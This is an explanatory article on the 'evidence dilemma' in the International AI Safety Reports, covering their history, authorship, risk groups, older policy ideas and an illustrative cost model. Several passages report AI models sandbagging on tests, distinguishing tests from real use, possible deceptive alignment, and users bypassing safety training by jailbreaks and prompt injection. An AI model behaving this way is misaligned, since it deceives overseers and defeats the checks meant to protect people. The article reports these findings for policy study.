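# The "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report

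## Who commissioned the report, who wrote it and what it covers

The "evidence dilemma" is the choice governments face when a technology changes faster than researchers can study its dangers. The term comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on advanced artificial intelligence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. A government that acts on thin evidence may put effort into measures that are ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for firm evidence, the harm may come before any defence is ready, and in some cases may become impossible to prevent. Bengio and his co-writers did not tell governments which error to prefer. The stated aim of the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is to help policymakers through the dilemma. A separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs,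 described much the same difficulty in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 report

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed there to support a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models of the day. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a UK government statement from the summit's second day, sets out the terms. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work and promised to run its secretariat. Bengio's team was to summarise the best existing research rather than do its own, identify the most important areas for further research, and deliver the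 report in time for the next summit. It was not to recommend policy or regulation.

Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded, later wrote in its *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that this arrangement was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. However, government delegates approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, while on the AI report governments comment through their nominees and the Chair decides.

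Bengio's team had a first version ready in about six months. Seventy-five experts contributed to this Interim Report, in full the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which came out in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit. The 2025 report followed on 29 January, a few weeks later than originally planned but in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris that February.

The report was already slightly out of date when it was published. The writers had stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then shared early test results for a model named o3 before the report came out. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that the results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team finished writing,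 and added that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information on how o3 handled open-ended, real-world work. He took the episode as an example of the evidence dilemma, because test scores had jumped but no body of evidence showed what that meant for safety.

In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter supplements, the Key Updates. Bengio explained in the foreword to the first that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered the gains AI systems had made in mathematics, coding and autonomous work since January, and what those gains meant for biological risk, cyber security and human oversight. The same team's *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The team counted at least 12 companies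 with published frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, more than double the number at the start of the year.

The 2026 report came out on 3 February, shortly before India hosted the next summit in the series. More than 100 experts contributed to it. The lead writers were now Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria. They used new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to present specific scenarios and forecasts for the years to 2030.

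### The 96 experts and the final say

In his foreword to the 2025 report, Bengio puts the number of experts involved at 96, a total that includes him as Chair. Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Mila, was the scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera, of the KIRA Center, was the lead writer. Another 28 people formed the writing group, most of them from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Thirty-two senior advisers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, gave the writers direction and advice. The other 33 sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee each from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

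Governments and international organisations chose only the 33 panel members, and Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers himself. Mila, however, presented all 96 experts as nominees of governments and international organisations, and the UK government rounded the number up to 100 on its web page for the report, *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

The panel's nominees included officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, and academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. New Zealand, which is not on the Bletchley list, had a seat from the Interim Report onwards, and the OECD joined for the 2025 report.

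In 2025, most of the secretariat's staff worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the rest worked at Mila. The secretariat handled recruitment, convened the panel, collated its comments and organised an outside review, in which 14 companies and 19 civil-society and research bodies took part. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the 2025 list but is on the 2026 one. The British government has said that it will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. For the 2026 report, the secretariat was still based in London and Montréal.

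As Chair, Bengio had the final say on content. The rules date from February 2024 and are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Chair decides the scope, the membership of the writing group and the final wording. The panel meets at least twice for each report to comment on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring panel members to agreement, and the Chair decides any point that remains in dispute. Panel members who still object when they see the near-final version may ask for a footnote or an appendix that records their view. The Interim Report ends with a short section of this kind, headed "Differing views".

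The Chair and writers controlled what the report says, but governments defined their task. The UK government stated on its web page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The rules support this as far as the text goes, since no company or ministry had a vote or a veto, and the Chair and writers took up reviewers' comments where they saw fit. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him and that the British government had agreed to it. But governments had set the mandate, including the ban on recommendations, and British officials staffed the office that advised Bengio on whom to recruit and on how to make the report suitable for a policy audience.

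The 2025 report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. The 2026 report adds that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and did not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. It lists 29 nominating countries, which do not include the United States, although the United States had a nominee in 2025.

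### General-purpose AI and nothing else

The Bletchley mandate concerned frontier AI. The International AI Safety Report narrowed this to general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The writers chose this focus because general-purpose AI had advanced especially fast and researchers had studied its risks less than those of other kinds of AI.

The report defines general-purpose models and systems separately. A model is the mathematical core that training produces. A system is a usable product that combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system built on it. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so, for example by training it further on a smaller dataset or by wording its instructions in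 a particular way. It remains general-purpose if someone then adapts it to a narrower job. A system is general-purpose if it contains a general-purpose model.

The International AI Safety Report classes a model as general-purpose based only on the variety of tasks it can perform. A model that handles only text can qualify, and so can one that works within a single science, provided its tasks there are distinct enough. The report's example of the latter is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. This definition is much less demanding than that of "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all mental work. Several models already met the report's definition in 2024.

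The report's definition of general-purpose AI excludes "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. Narrow systems help to screen job applicants, detect tumours and steer weapons, and they can do serious harm. The report uses evidence about them where it helps but does not assess their risks, and it leaves autonomous weapons to other international forums. It focuses on general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones of late 2024.

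### Risks, without benefits or advice

The International AI Safety Report calls the current and potential benefits of general-purpose AI "vast" but leaves them out of its scope. It acknowledges that sound policymaking has to consider benefits and risks together. The omission matters a good deal for the evidence dilemma because acting too early could delay or prevent useful medicines, tools and services, and the report contains no estimate of that loss to weigh against the risks. It also leaves aside how different approaches to regulation might affect how quickly companies develop AI and the public adopts it.

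The report is barred from giving policy advice, but about a third of its subject matter is risk management. This part covers how developers can test models, train them to behave more safely, and monitor them once they are in use. The writers explain what each technique can do and where it fails. They describe these as techniques that companies can use and regulators can require, but do not tell regulators which ones to require. They say each government should decide how much caution to show towards an ambiguous risk. Their job was to set out the research published before the December cut-off, including some that had not been peer reviewed, and to identify the gaps in it.

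### Three groups of risk

The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks by how the harm comes about. **Malicious use** is the deliberate use of general-purpose AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to extract money from the victim's relatives. **Malfunctions** cause harm that no user intended, such as when a chatbot gives false medical advice or a system that ranks people treats some groups worse than others. This category includes loss of control, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. **Systemic risks** arise from the wide use of general-purpose AI across a society rather than from what any single model can do. If many hospitals and banks relied on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt all of them at once.

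The groups have stayed the same since the Interim Report. What they contain has not.

| Group | In the 2025 report | In the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
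| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The 2025 report also divided harms from all three groups by how strong the evidence for them was. It classed scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs, unreliable answers and violations of privacy as already well established. It listed large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as harms for which evidence was only gradually emerging. Experts drew very different conclusions from the same evidence on these emerging harms, with some placing them decades away and others within the next few years.

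The list in the 2026 report is shorter because the report concentrates on "emerging risks", a phrase Bengio and colleagues use for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks were already causing harm when the report appeared, as criminals were using AI for fraud and blackmail. Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage no longer have separate chapters, partly because the new UN panel, whose 40 members come from many fields, was to take a broader view. Bengio argued for the change on the grounds that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. By that reasoning, the series has moved towards the risks that governments are most likely to have to make decisions about before the evidence is in.

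## What the report means by an evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes all or part of the evidence dilemma in five places, with slight differences between them.

### Five versions of one claim

| Place in the 2025 report | What may go wrong if governments act early | What may go wrong if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| Key findings | Measures prove ineffective or unnecessary | Society is unprepared, or can no longer reduce the risk at all |
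| Executive summary, on risk management | Measures prove unnecessary | Society is vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly |
| Section 3.2.2, on societal challenges | As in the key findings | As in the key findings |
| Section 2.2.3, on loss of control | Preparation costs something, and the risk may never materialise | Too little time remains for the necessary work |
| Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

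The report explains the evidence dilemma most fully in its key findings. Because AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, policymakers will often have to weigh its benefits and risks "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". Section 3.2.2 repeats the passage almost word for word in a discussion of why regulation falls behind the market. The report lists the dilemma among the societal obstacles to managing AI risk, along with competition between companies and unclear legal liability, and covers technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of testing models, in a separate section.

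The executive summary calls the choice a "trade-off" and assigns it to "decision-makers", which could include the managers of AI companies. It also contrasts early action with waiting for "conclusive" evidence, while the key findings refer to "stronger" evidence. A health ministry that wants to see two more trials of a drug is waiting for stronger evidence, while one that wants conclusive evidence would wait until no reasonable doubt remained. Hardly anyone asks for conclusive evidence, so it is much easier to agree that waiting for it is dangerous. Only the executive summary notes that decision-makers with incomplete evidence may not know whether a risk has already emerged.

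The passage on loss of control is more conditional. The report argues that if this risk is substantial, reducing it will take a great deal of advance work, both on unsolved technical problems and on governments' ability to test and oversee AI. Waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for this work, at least if AI advances extremely fast and "deceptive alignment" is common. An AI system is deceptively aligned if it tends to act against its developers' intentions but behaves well at first. That good behaviour would hide the danger, so the evidence would come late even if AI advanced slowly. This is the only version of the dilemma that mentions the costs of preparation.

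In his note on o3, Bengio describes the lack of evidence but does not use the term "evidence dilemma". He also does not discuss what might go wrong if governments acted on the test scores or ignored them.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the five passages give the following argument. The numbering is a reconstruction, and the writers leave the last premise largely unspoken.

1. General-purpose AI sometimes gains capabilities quickly and unexpectedly, and new risks can come with them.
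2. Researchers need time to gather evidence about a risk, so governments will often have little of it when they need it.
3. While the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will materialise or already has.
4. Some defences take a long time to build, so a government that starts only when the risk is clear may finish too late.
5. A measure that a government adopts on thin evidence may not work, or may guard against a danger that never comes.
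6. A useless measure and an avoidable harm are both losses, and governments should care about avoiding each of them.

For some AI risks, governments will have to decide without strong evidence whether to act or wait, and either choice may turn out to be a mistake.

The first five premises are empirical. Researchers could in principle measure how fast AI advances, how long studies take, how long defences take to build and how often early rules turn out to be mistaken, although the report gives no figures for these when it states the dilemma. The claim that both kinds of loss matter is a value judgement. Someone who thought that governments should never restrict a company without proof of harm would reject it and see no dilemma.

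Calling evidence "strong" also involves a value judgement. Whether evidence is strong enough depends on the decision it is meant to support and how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that a drug company should demand much better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxin than a manufacturer needs to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is sound. By the same reasoning, two governments could agree on the results of every study of an AI risk and still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

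The word "unnecessary" also needs careful reading. If governments prepare for an AI risk that never materialises, their preparations will have been unnecessary in hindsight, but they may still have been right to prepare. Similarly, a family whose house never burns down may still have been sensible to buy fire insurance.

The argument that waiting may be too late depends on three lengths of time. Let R be the time from the first credible warning until serious harm, E the time researchers need to produce evidence that would convince a government, and D the time needed to build a defence. A government that waits for the evidence is too late whenever

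E + D > R.

If a harm is four years away, and gathering evidence takes three years and building a defence then takes two, the defence arrives a year late. Fast progress in AI shortens the time before the harm. Weak tests and corporate secrecy lengthen the time needed to gather evidence, and unsolved technical problems lengthen the time needed to build defences. Even if AI improved at a steady rate, governments would still face the dilemma if the evidence or the defences were slow enough.

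The conclusion is modest because the premises are hedged with words like "may" and "sometimes". The report does not estimate how likely each mistake is or which would do more harm, and it points to early warning systems that might make the choice easier. It does assert with some confidence that good evidence will often come late.

### Why the evidence comes late

One reason is that capabilities can rise in jumps. Researchers who spent 2024 studying that year's models knew little about o3 when OpenAI announced its scores in December. Much of the gain came from "inference scaling", letting a model use more computing power on each problem, for example to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio wrote that working out what this meant for safety would be an urgent task for the following weeks and months.

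Some jumps in measured ability come from how researchers score tests. Suppose a model must get all five steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes about 8% of its attempts. If it improves to 90% on each step, it completes about 59%, more than seven times as many. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explains many apparently sudden abilities, and that scores which give partial credit often rise smoothly. If they are right, finer tests could give governments earlier warning of some advances. But the danger may still jump, because a cyberattack with four correct steps out of five usually fails, so a model that gets all five right poses a new kind of threat.

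Tests also fail to show how a model will behave once people use it, a problem known as the evaluation gap. A developer tests a new model on fixed sets of questions and on attacks its testers think of. It then releases the model to millions of people, who use it in ways the testers never tried, so some faults appear only after release. When OpenAI released o1, the predecessor of o3, users found ways around its safety training within days. Three weeks after the release, researchers publicised a method that reliably bypassed that training.

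Bengio and colleagues added examples in 2026. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Another team reviewed more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong test scores. Some models have complied with harmful requests, despite their safety training, when a user put the request in the past tense.

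The 2026 report describes two further obstacles. In experiments, some models have performed worse on tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call "sandbagging". Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Test scores also often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so a government that reacted to every high score would sometimes act on a risk that didn't exist. The evaluation gap therefore makes governments more likely both to act too early and to act too late.

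The term "evaluation gap" changed meaning between the two editions. In 2025 Bengio's team used it for the gap between existing safety tests and the standard of testing that government rules and company promises assumed. By 2026 it meant the difference between a system's results in tests and its behaviour in the world. The older meaning matters directly for policy, because requiring a company to test for a danger does little good if no adequate test exists.

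Sometimes the evidence exists but governments do not have it. The International AI Safety Report calls this an information gap. A company knows what data it trained a model on, which safety problems arose along the way and how the model did on internal tests. It often shares little of this, especially before release, citing commercial and safety reasons. For example, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have found that removing certain material from the training data can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. An outside auditor who cannot see the data cannot tell whether a company did this.

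Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap by building a comparable model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any they sell, so outside researchers may be studying the problems of older systems while company staff already work with newer ones. By 2026 several jurisdictions had set up transparency and incident-reporting schemes, but Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge how useful these would be.

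Some evidence is missing because it is classified, and waiting does not supply it as it would the results of an unfinished study. The 2025 International AI Safety Report notes that a full assessment of biological and chemical risk is difficult because governments keep much of the relevant research secret. It cites published experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access did. Judging how much a better plan would help an attacker also requires knowing what stops weapons programmes from succeeding, and the people who know most about that often cannot publish. A government with its own weapons scientists may therefore have better evidence than any public report can offer, while a government without them may never see it.

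Tests for such dangers are hard to run even without the secrecy. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, a tester may have to ask it to do some of the work.

Some harms take years to show. The 2025 report treats this delay mainly as an economic problem. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harms that appear long after the sale and fall on other people, as happened with pollution and tobacco. But delay also slows the gathering of evidence. Cigarettes were a mass product for decades before epidemiologists firmly tied them to lung cancer around 1950. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar question about children who use AI at school. If pupils who rely on a chatbot write worse essays this term, they may be adjusting to a new tool or losing a skill for good. Researchers would have to follow them for years to find out, and by then the pupils would have left school and the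 chatbot would be out of date.

With this last cause, the harm builds up gradually, without sudden jumps, but E is so long that many people may be affected before anyone can measure the damage.

### The cheating example

The International AI Safety Report gives one example of a risk that arrived suddenly. According to its executive summary, academic cheating with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. The summary does not cite a study for this claim. This was presumably the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

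Surveys support part of the claim. Josh Freeman of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, published one of the earliest large ones, *Provide or Punish?* (2024), about 14 months after ChatGPT appeared. Of more than 1,000 UK undergraduates, 53% said they had used generative AI to help prepare work for assessment, but only 5% said they had included AI-written text without editing it. AI use had become widespread. Whether cheating had too depends on which uses count as cheating, and universities were still deciding that. Students may also have been reluctant to admit to the most serious cheating.

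It is harder to tell whether students cheated more in total. *Cheating in the Age of Generative AI* (Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous surveys that US high-school students filled in before and after ChatGPT's release. For years before the release, well over half had typically admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month. The rates stayed roughly level afterward, though some students had apparently changed their method.

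British university records suggest something similar. Michael Goodier reported in the Guardian's *Revealed: Thousands of UK university students caught cheating using AI* (2025) that universities had confirmed 5.1 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Confirmed cases of traditional plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000. These figures include only confirmed cases, and AI use is much harder to prove than copying, so the real increase in AI cheating may have been considerably larger.

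The example is sound if it means that a new form of cheating spread within about a year, but much weaker if it means that academic dishonesty as a whole surged. The two readings lead to different policies. In 2023, a school had little new to react to if it cared about how many pupils cheated, but it had a serious problem if it cared whether its essays still measured what pupils had learned.

The example also only partly fits the report's explanation, which is that capabilities progressed rapidly. AI models could already write passable prose before ChatGPT, and OpenAI had offered its earlier model GPT-3 to software developers since 2020. The change in late 2022 was mostly in access, since anyone could now use a free chat window without technical knowledge. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The risk in this case came from a jump in adoption, which a government watching only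 test scores would have missed.

Cheating is also a relatively mild case. Teachers could respond afterwards with supervised exams or spoken tests, and no school lost the chance to act by waiting. The example supports the premise that risks can appear quickly, but not the premise that late defences may be useless. The second premise matters more for the biological and loss-of-control risks that the writers had in mind.

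### From precaution to "even harmful"

The Interim Report of May 2024 contained parts of the argument but not yet the dilemma. It said that regulators would struggle to fill gaps after the fact in such a fast-moving market, because a new rule might be out of date by the time it took effect. It also said that a large risk of loss of control could require fundamental progress on technical problems, and that it was unclear whether this would take "many years of preparatory work". Both passages give reasons to start early, but neither considers that an early measure might be a mistake.

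The conclusion of the 2024 interim report says that because the impact of AI would probably be profound and progress might stay rapid, "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to build consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. The 2025 report has nearly the same sentence in its conclusion but leaves out the precautionary principle. It replaces a principle that favours caution with a dilemma in which either choice can go wrong. It still calls for urgent work on research and international agreement, which are useful whichever way the evidence turns out.

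The 2026 report changed the wording again. Its statements of the dilemma no longer say that early measures may be "unnecessary". The introduction and section 3.1 say that such measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", and the executive summary warns of "entrenching ineffective interventions". A measure is unnecessary if the danger never comes, and the only loss is then the resources spent on it. A harmful measure does damage of its own, possibly even when the danger is real. If a bad rule becomes entrenched, governments may be unable to remove it once they learn better.

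The 2026 report contains a possible example, although it does not present it as one. Some regulations decide which models need extra safeguards by the amount of computing power used in training. Inference scaling lets developers improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a threshold based on training may miss some of the systems it was meant to catch. The threshold was a reasonable proxy for danger when lawmakers chose it, but replacing it will take effort if companies and regulators have since organised their work around it.

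The case against waiting became milder in 2026. Bengio's team wrote in 2025 that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk. The 2026 writers say that waiting could leave society "vulnerable", in one place to "potentially serious negative impacts". Together, the two changes make the later version more sceptical of early action, though the writers do not say that they intended this. They still use both "stronger" and "conclusive" for the evidence that governments might wait for, so that ambiguity remains.

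The 2026 report also gives a different account of the cause. The 2025 report attributed the dilemma to the "pace and unpredictability" of progress. Section 3.1 of the 2026 report attributes it to "gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries", the latter being what the earlier report called information gaps. These are two of the four headings under which the 2026 report lists ten challenges. The other two, market failures and problems of institutional design and coordination, make the situation worse. Companies that test their models for longer may lose customers to companies that do not, and harms can cross the borders where a country's laws stop. According to the report, these difficulties persist "even when evidence is available". If so, strong evidence would end the dilemma without guaranteeing that anyone acted on it.

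The 2026 introduction still begins by contrasting capabilities that evolve quickly with evidence that takes time to collect, but the shift of emphasis away from speed has practical consequences. If speed were the only cause, governments could escape the dilemma only by slowing AI down or learning to act faster. If ignorance and secrecy are also causes, better tests and more disclosure would ease it even if AI kept improving at the same rate. A slowdown would also help little if nobody used the extra time to find out more.

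### Collingridge's dilemma and the precautionary principle

The idea that knowledge about a technology comes too late is much older than general-purpose AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, he argued, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the economy and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century judged that the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People understood the other effects of cars on cities only after they had built cities around them.

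Both dilemmas start from early ignorance, but they differ in why delay is harmful. In Collingridge's dilemma, the government can see the harm and knows what it would like to change, but too much already depends on the technology. Bengio and his co-writers worry mainly that the harm will strike before there is a defence. An AI-assisted biological attack could happen while the economy still depended little on AI, so Collingridge's reasoning would not apply to it. The two arguments are most alike for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, so control becomes impossible almost as soon as the model is released. Even then, control is lost because the model has been copied, whether or not society depends on it.

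Collingridge and the report also differ on what is wrong with acting early. Collingridge thought that early control was easy but that it was hard to know where to apply it. The report does not claim that early control is easy, and it describes the risk that the measure itself may turn out badly. In the 2026 version, the rule is what becomes entrenched, whereas Collingridge worried about entrenched technology. A government that took both warnings seriously would want to keep its technologies and its regulations easy to change. This is close to Collingridge's advice that decision-makers favour options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. The report is not allowed to recommend policy, so it only describes the dilemma.

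Finally, Collingridge assumed that wide use of a technology would eventually reveal its effects. That may not hold for a model that conceals its faults or for research that stays secret. But wide use would reveal most of the everyday harms that AI causes, so his account may fit those harms better than the newer one does.

Unlike both dilemmas, the precautionary principle is a rule for what governments should do. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which the countries at the UN's Earth Summit adopted in 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle*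 (2014), defended a strict version but reserved it for risks of total and irreversible ruin.

Under both the evidence dilemma and the Rio version, governments may have to act without certainty. The Rio text requires early measures to be cost-effective, but it also bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay. The evidence dilemma leaves every option open and adds that early measures may fail. The dilemma does not arise for a government that adopts a strict precautionary rule, because it has already decided to act, or for one that refuses to act without proof. It arises only for a government that fears both acting too early and waiting too long, which is why the value judgement in the sixth premise is needed.

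People on different sides of the AI debate have since used the tension between precaution and evidence differently. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which critically examines calls for a higher standard of evidence, describes an argument against the precautionary principle by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2025 report. They held that policymakers should stay noncommittal under uncertainty and not act on speculative estimates of future AI risks.

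Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which covers the dangers of artificial general intelligence, argues that severe harms call for precaution rather than a policy of "observe and mitigate". It accepts that precaution brings an evidence dilemma, since measures based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. The paper therefore proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy. Deferring a risk is safe only if it becomes visible before it causes harm. The researchers expect that deferred risks will, provided that safety research speeds up alongside AI.

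## Acting early, waiting, or tying action to evidence

A government can lose by acting too early or by waiting too long, and the International AI Safety Report offers no method for comparing the two losses. The illustrative model below, which is not from the report, compares them with a short calculation. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

### The two choices in numbers

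Suppose a government fears one particular harm from AI and has one measure available against it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the risk is real | 0.1 |
| H | Harm if the risk is real and nobody acts | 100 |
| C | Cost of the measure | 1 |
| f | Share of the harm that the measure prevents | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that a warning comes in time to act | varies |

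A government that acts now pays C whatever happens. If the risk turns out to be real, the measure prevents part of the harm and the rest, (1−f)H, still occurs. The average cost of acting now is

C + p(1−f)H.

A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real, because the model assumes that there are no false alarms. If the risk is real and a warning comes in time, the government adopts the measure late but successfully, so it pays C and suffers (1−f)H. If the warning comes too late, it suffers the whole of H. The average cost of waiting is

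p[q(C + (1−f)H) + (1−q)H].

A warning is in time if the evidence and the defence are both ready before the harm arrives.

Comparing the two costs shows that acting early is cheaper when

pf(1−q)H > C(1−pq).

The left side is the harm that early action prevents and waiting does not. It shrinks as warnings become more reliable, because a government that gets a timely warning can prevent the same harm later. The right side is the money that waiting saves. A government that waits pays for the measure only if the risk is real and the warning is timely, which happens with probability pq.

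With the example's values, acting now has an expected loss of 6, made up of 1 for the measure and an average of 5 for the harm it fails to stop. The expected loss from waiting depends on q.

| Chance of a timely warning (q) | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.55 | Act now |
| About 0.82 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.59 | Wait |
| 1 | 6 | 5.10 | Wait |

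In this example the risk has only a 10% chance of being real, so the early measure usually proves unnecessary. Acting early is still cheaper on average if the chance of a timely warning is only 50%. Two governments that agree on the danger and on the measure's price and effectiveness could therefore disagree about when to act only because one trusts its warning system more.

The model also gives a value for better warning. At q = 0.5, a sensible government acts now and loses 6. If it could raise q to 0.9, it would wait and lose 5.59, so the improvement is worth up to 0.41, about two-fifths of the cost of the measure itself. The gain is larger, 1.96, for a government that would have waited anyway, perhaps because its parliament would not pass a law without proof. Proposals for rules that mainly produce evidence rely on gains of this kind.

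### What the model leaves out

False alarms are the easiest omission to correct. Suppose that when the risk is not real, a false warning leads the government to adopt the measure 20% of the time. That adds 0.18 to the cost of waiting. At q = 0.9, the false-alarm rate would have to reach about 46% before waiting lost its advantage. The direct cost is small because a false alarm costs only C, whereas a missed warning allows harm 50 times as large that the measure would have prevented. But officials who have reacted to several false alarms may ignore the next warning, which lowers q.

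The model treats a harm of 100 as a loss that a government can weigh against other gains and losses. This makes little sense for an irreversible harm, such as the loss of control that some researchers fear, because nobody could make up for it later. Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait, because a government can still adopt a rule next year but may be unable to undo one that has become entrenched.

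Bengio and colleagues added in 2026 that early interventions may themselves be harmful. If a measure's harm is separate from the risk it targets, that harm adds to C. In the example, at q = 0.5, early action is worthwhile only if the measure's full cost is below about 2.6. That cost should include the value lost when useful products are delayed or never released. If the measure increases the danger it was meant to reduce, f is negative and early action is never worthwhile in the model.

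The biggest problem with this calculation is that nobody knows p, the chance that the risk is real. If q is 0.9, acting early is the better choice only if p exceeds about 17%. If q is 0.5, the threshold is about 4%. Experts who expect a harm within a few years and experts who think it is decades away could easily disagree about whether p is above either threshold.

### Safeguards that wait for a trigger

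According to the 2025 report, two approaches might make the dilemma less severe. One is to apply a particular safeguard as soon as new evidence of a risk appears. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Companies and governments had already begun work on both.

If-then commitments are promises to apply a safeguard when a stated sign of danger appears. A company first sets a threshold, usually an ability that it would consider dangerous in a model. The 2025 report quotes a developer that set its threshold at the point where a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer was worried about people who have some training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) but are not weapons experts.

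A model's abilities are easier to observe than its risks, which also depend on who uses it and what other obstacles they face. Some thresholds use direct estimates of risk. Others use the computing power that goes into training, which a company at least knows long before any harm could occur.

The company then tests its models, trying to bring out everything they can do, since a half-hearted attempt could make a dangerous model look safe. Companies differ in how often they test and in how far below a dangerous level of ability they set the alert threshold. A company that tests every six months could miss a dangerous ability for nearly six months if the model acquired it just after a test. Google DeepMind's framework contains "early warning evaluations" with their own alert thresholds. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but produces more false alarms.

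Next, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Test results are often ambiguous, so it matters what the company does when it cannot tell. According to the Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models might help people create biological weapons. These models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All three companies reported adding protections as a precaution.

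Those protections included stronger security, limits on how people could use the models and real-time monitoring. Under some frameworks, a company must also stop development or withhold a model. However, developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show that attackers who had ten tries could get round the safeguards about half the time with "prompt injection", the use of inputs designed to defeat them.

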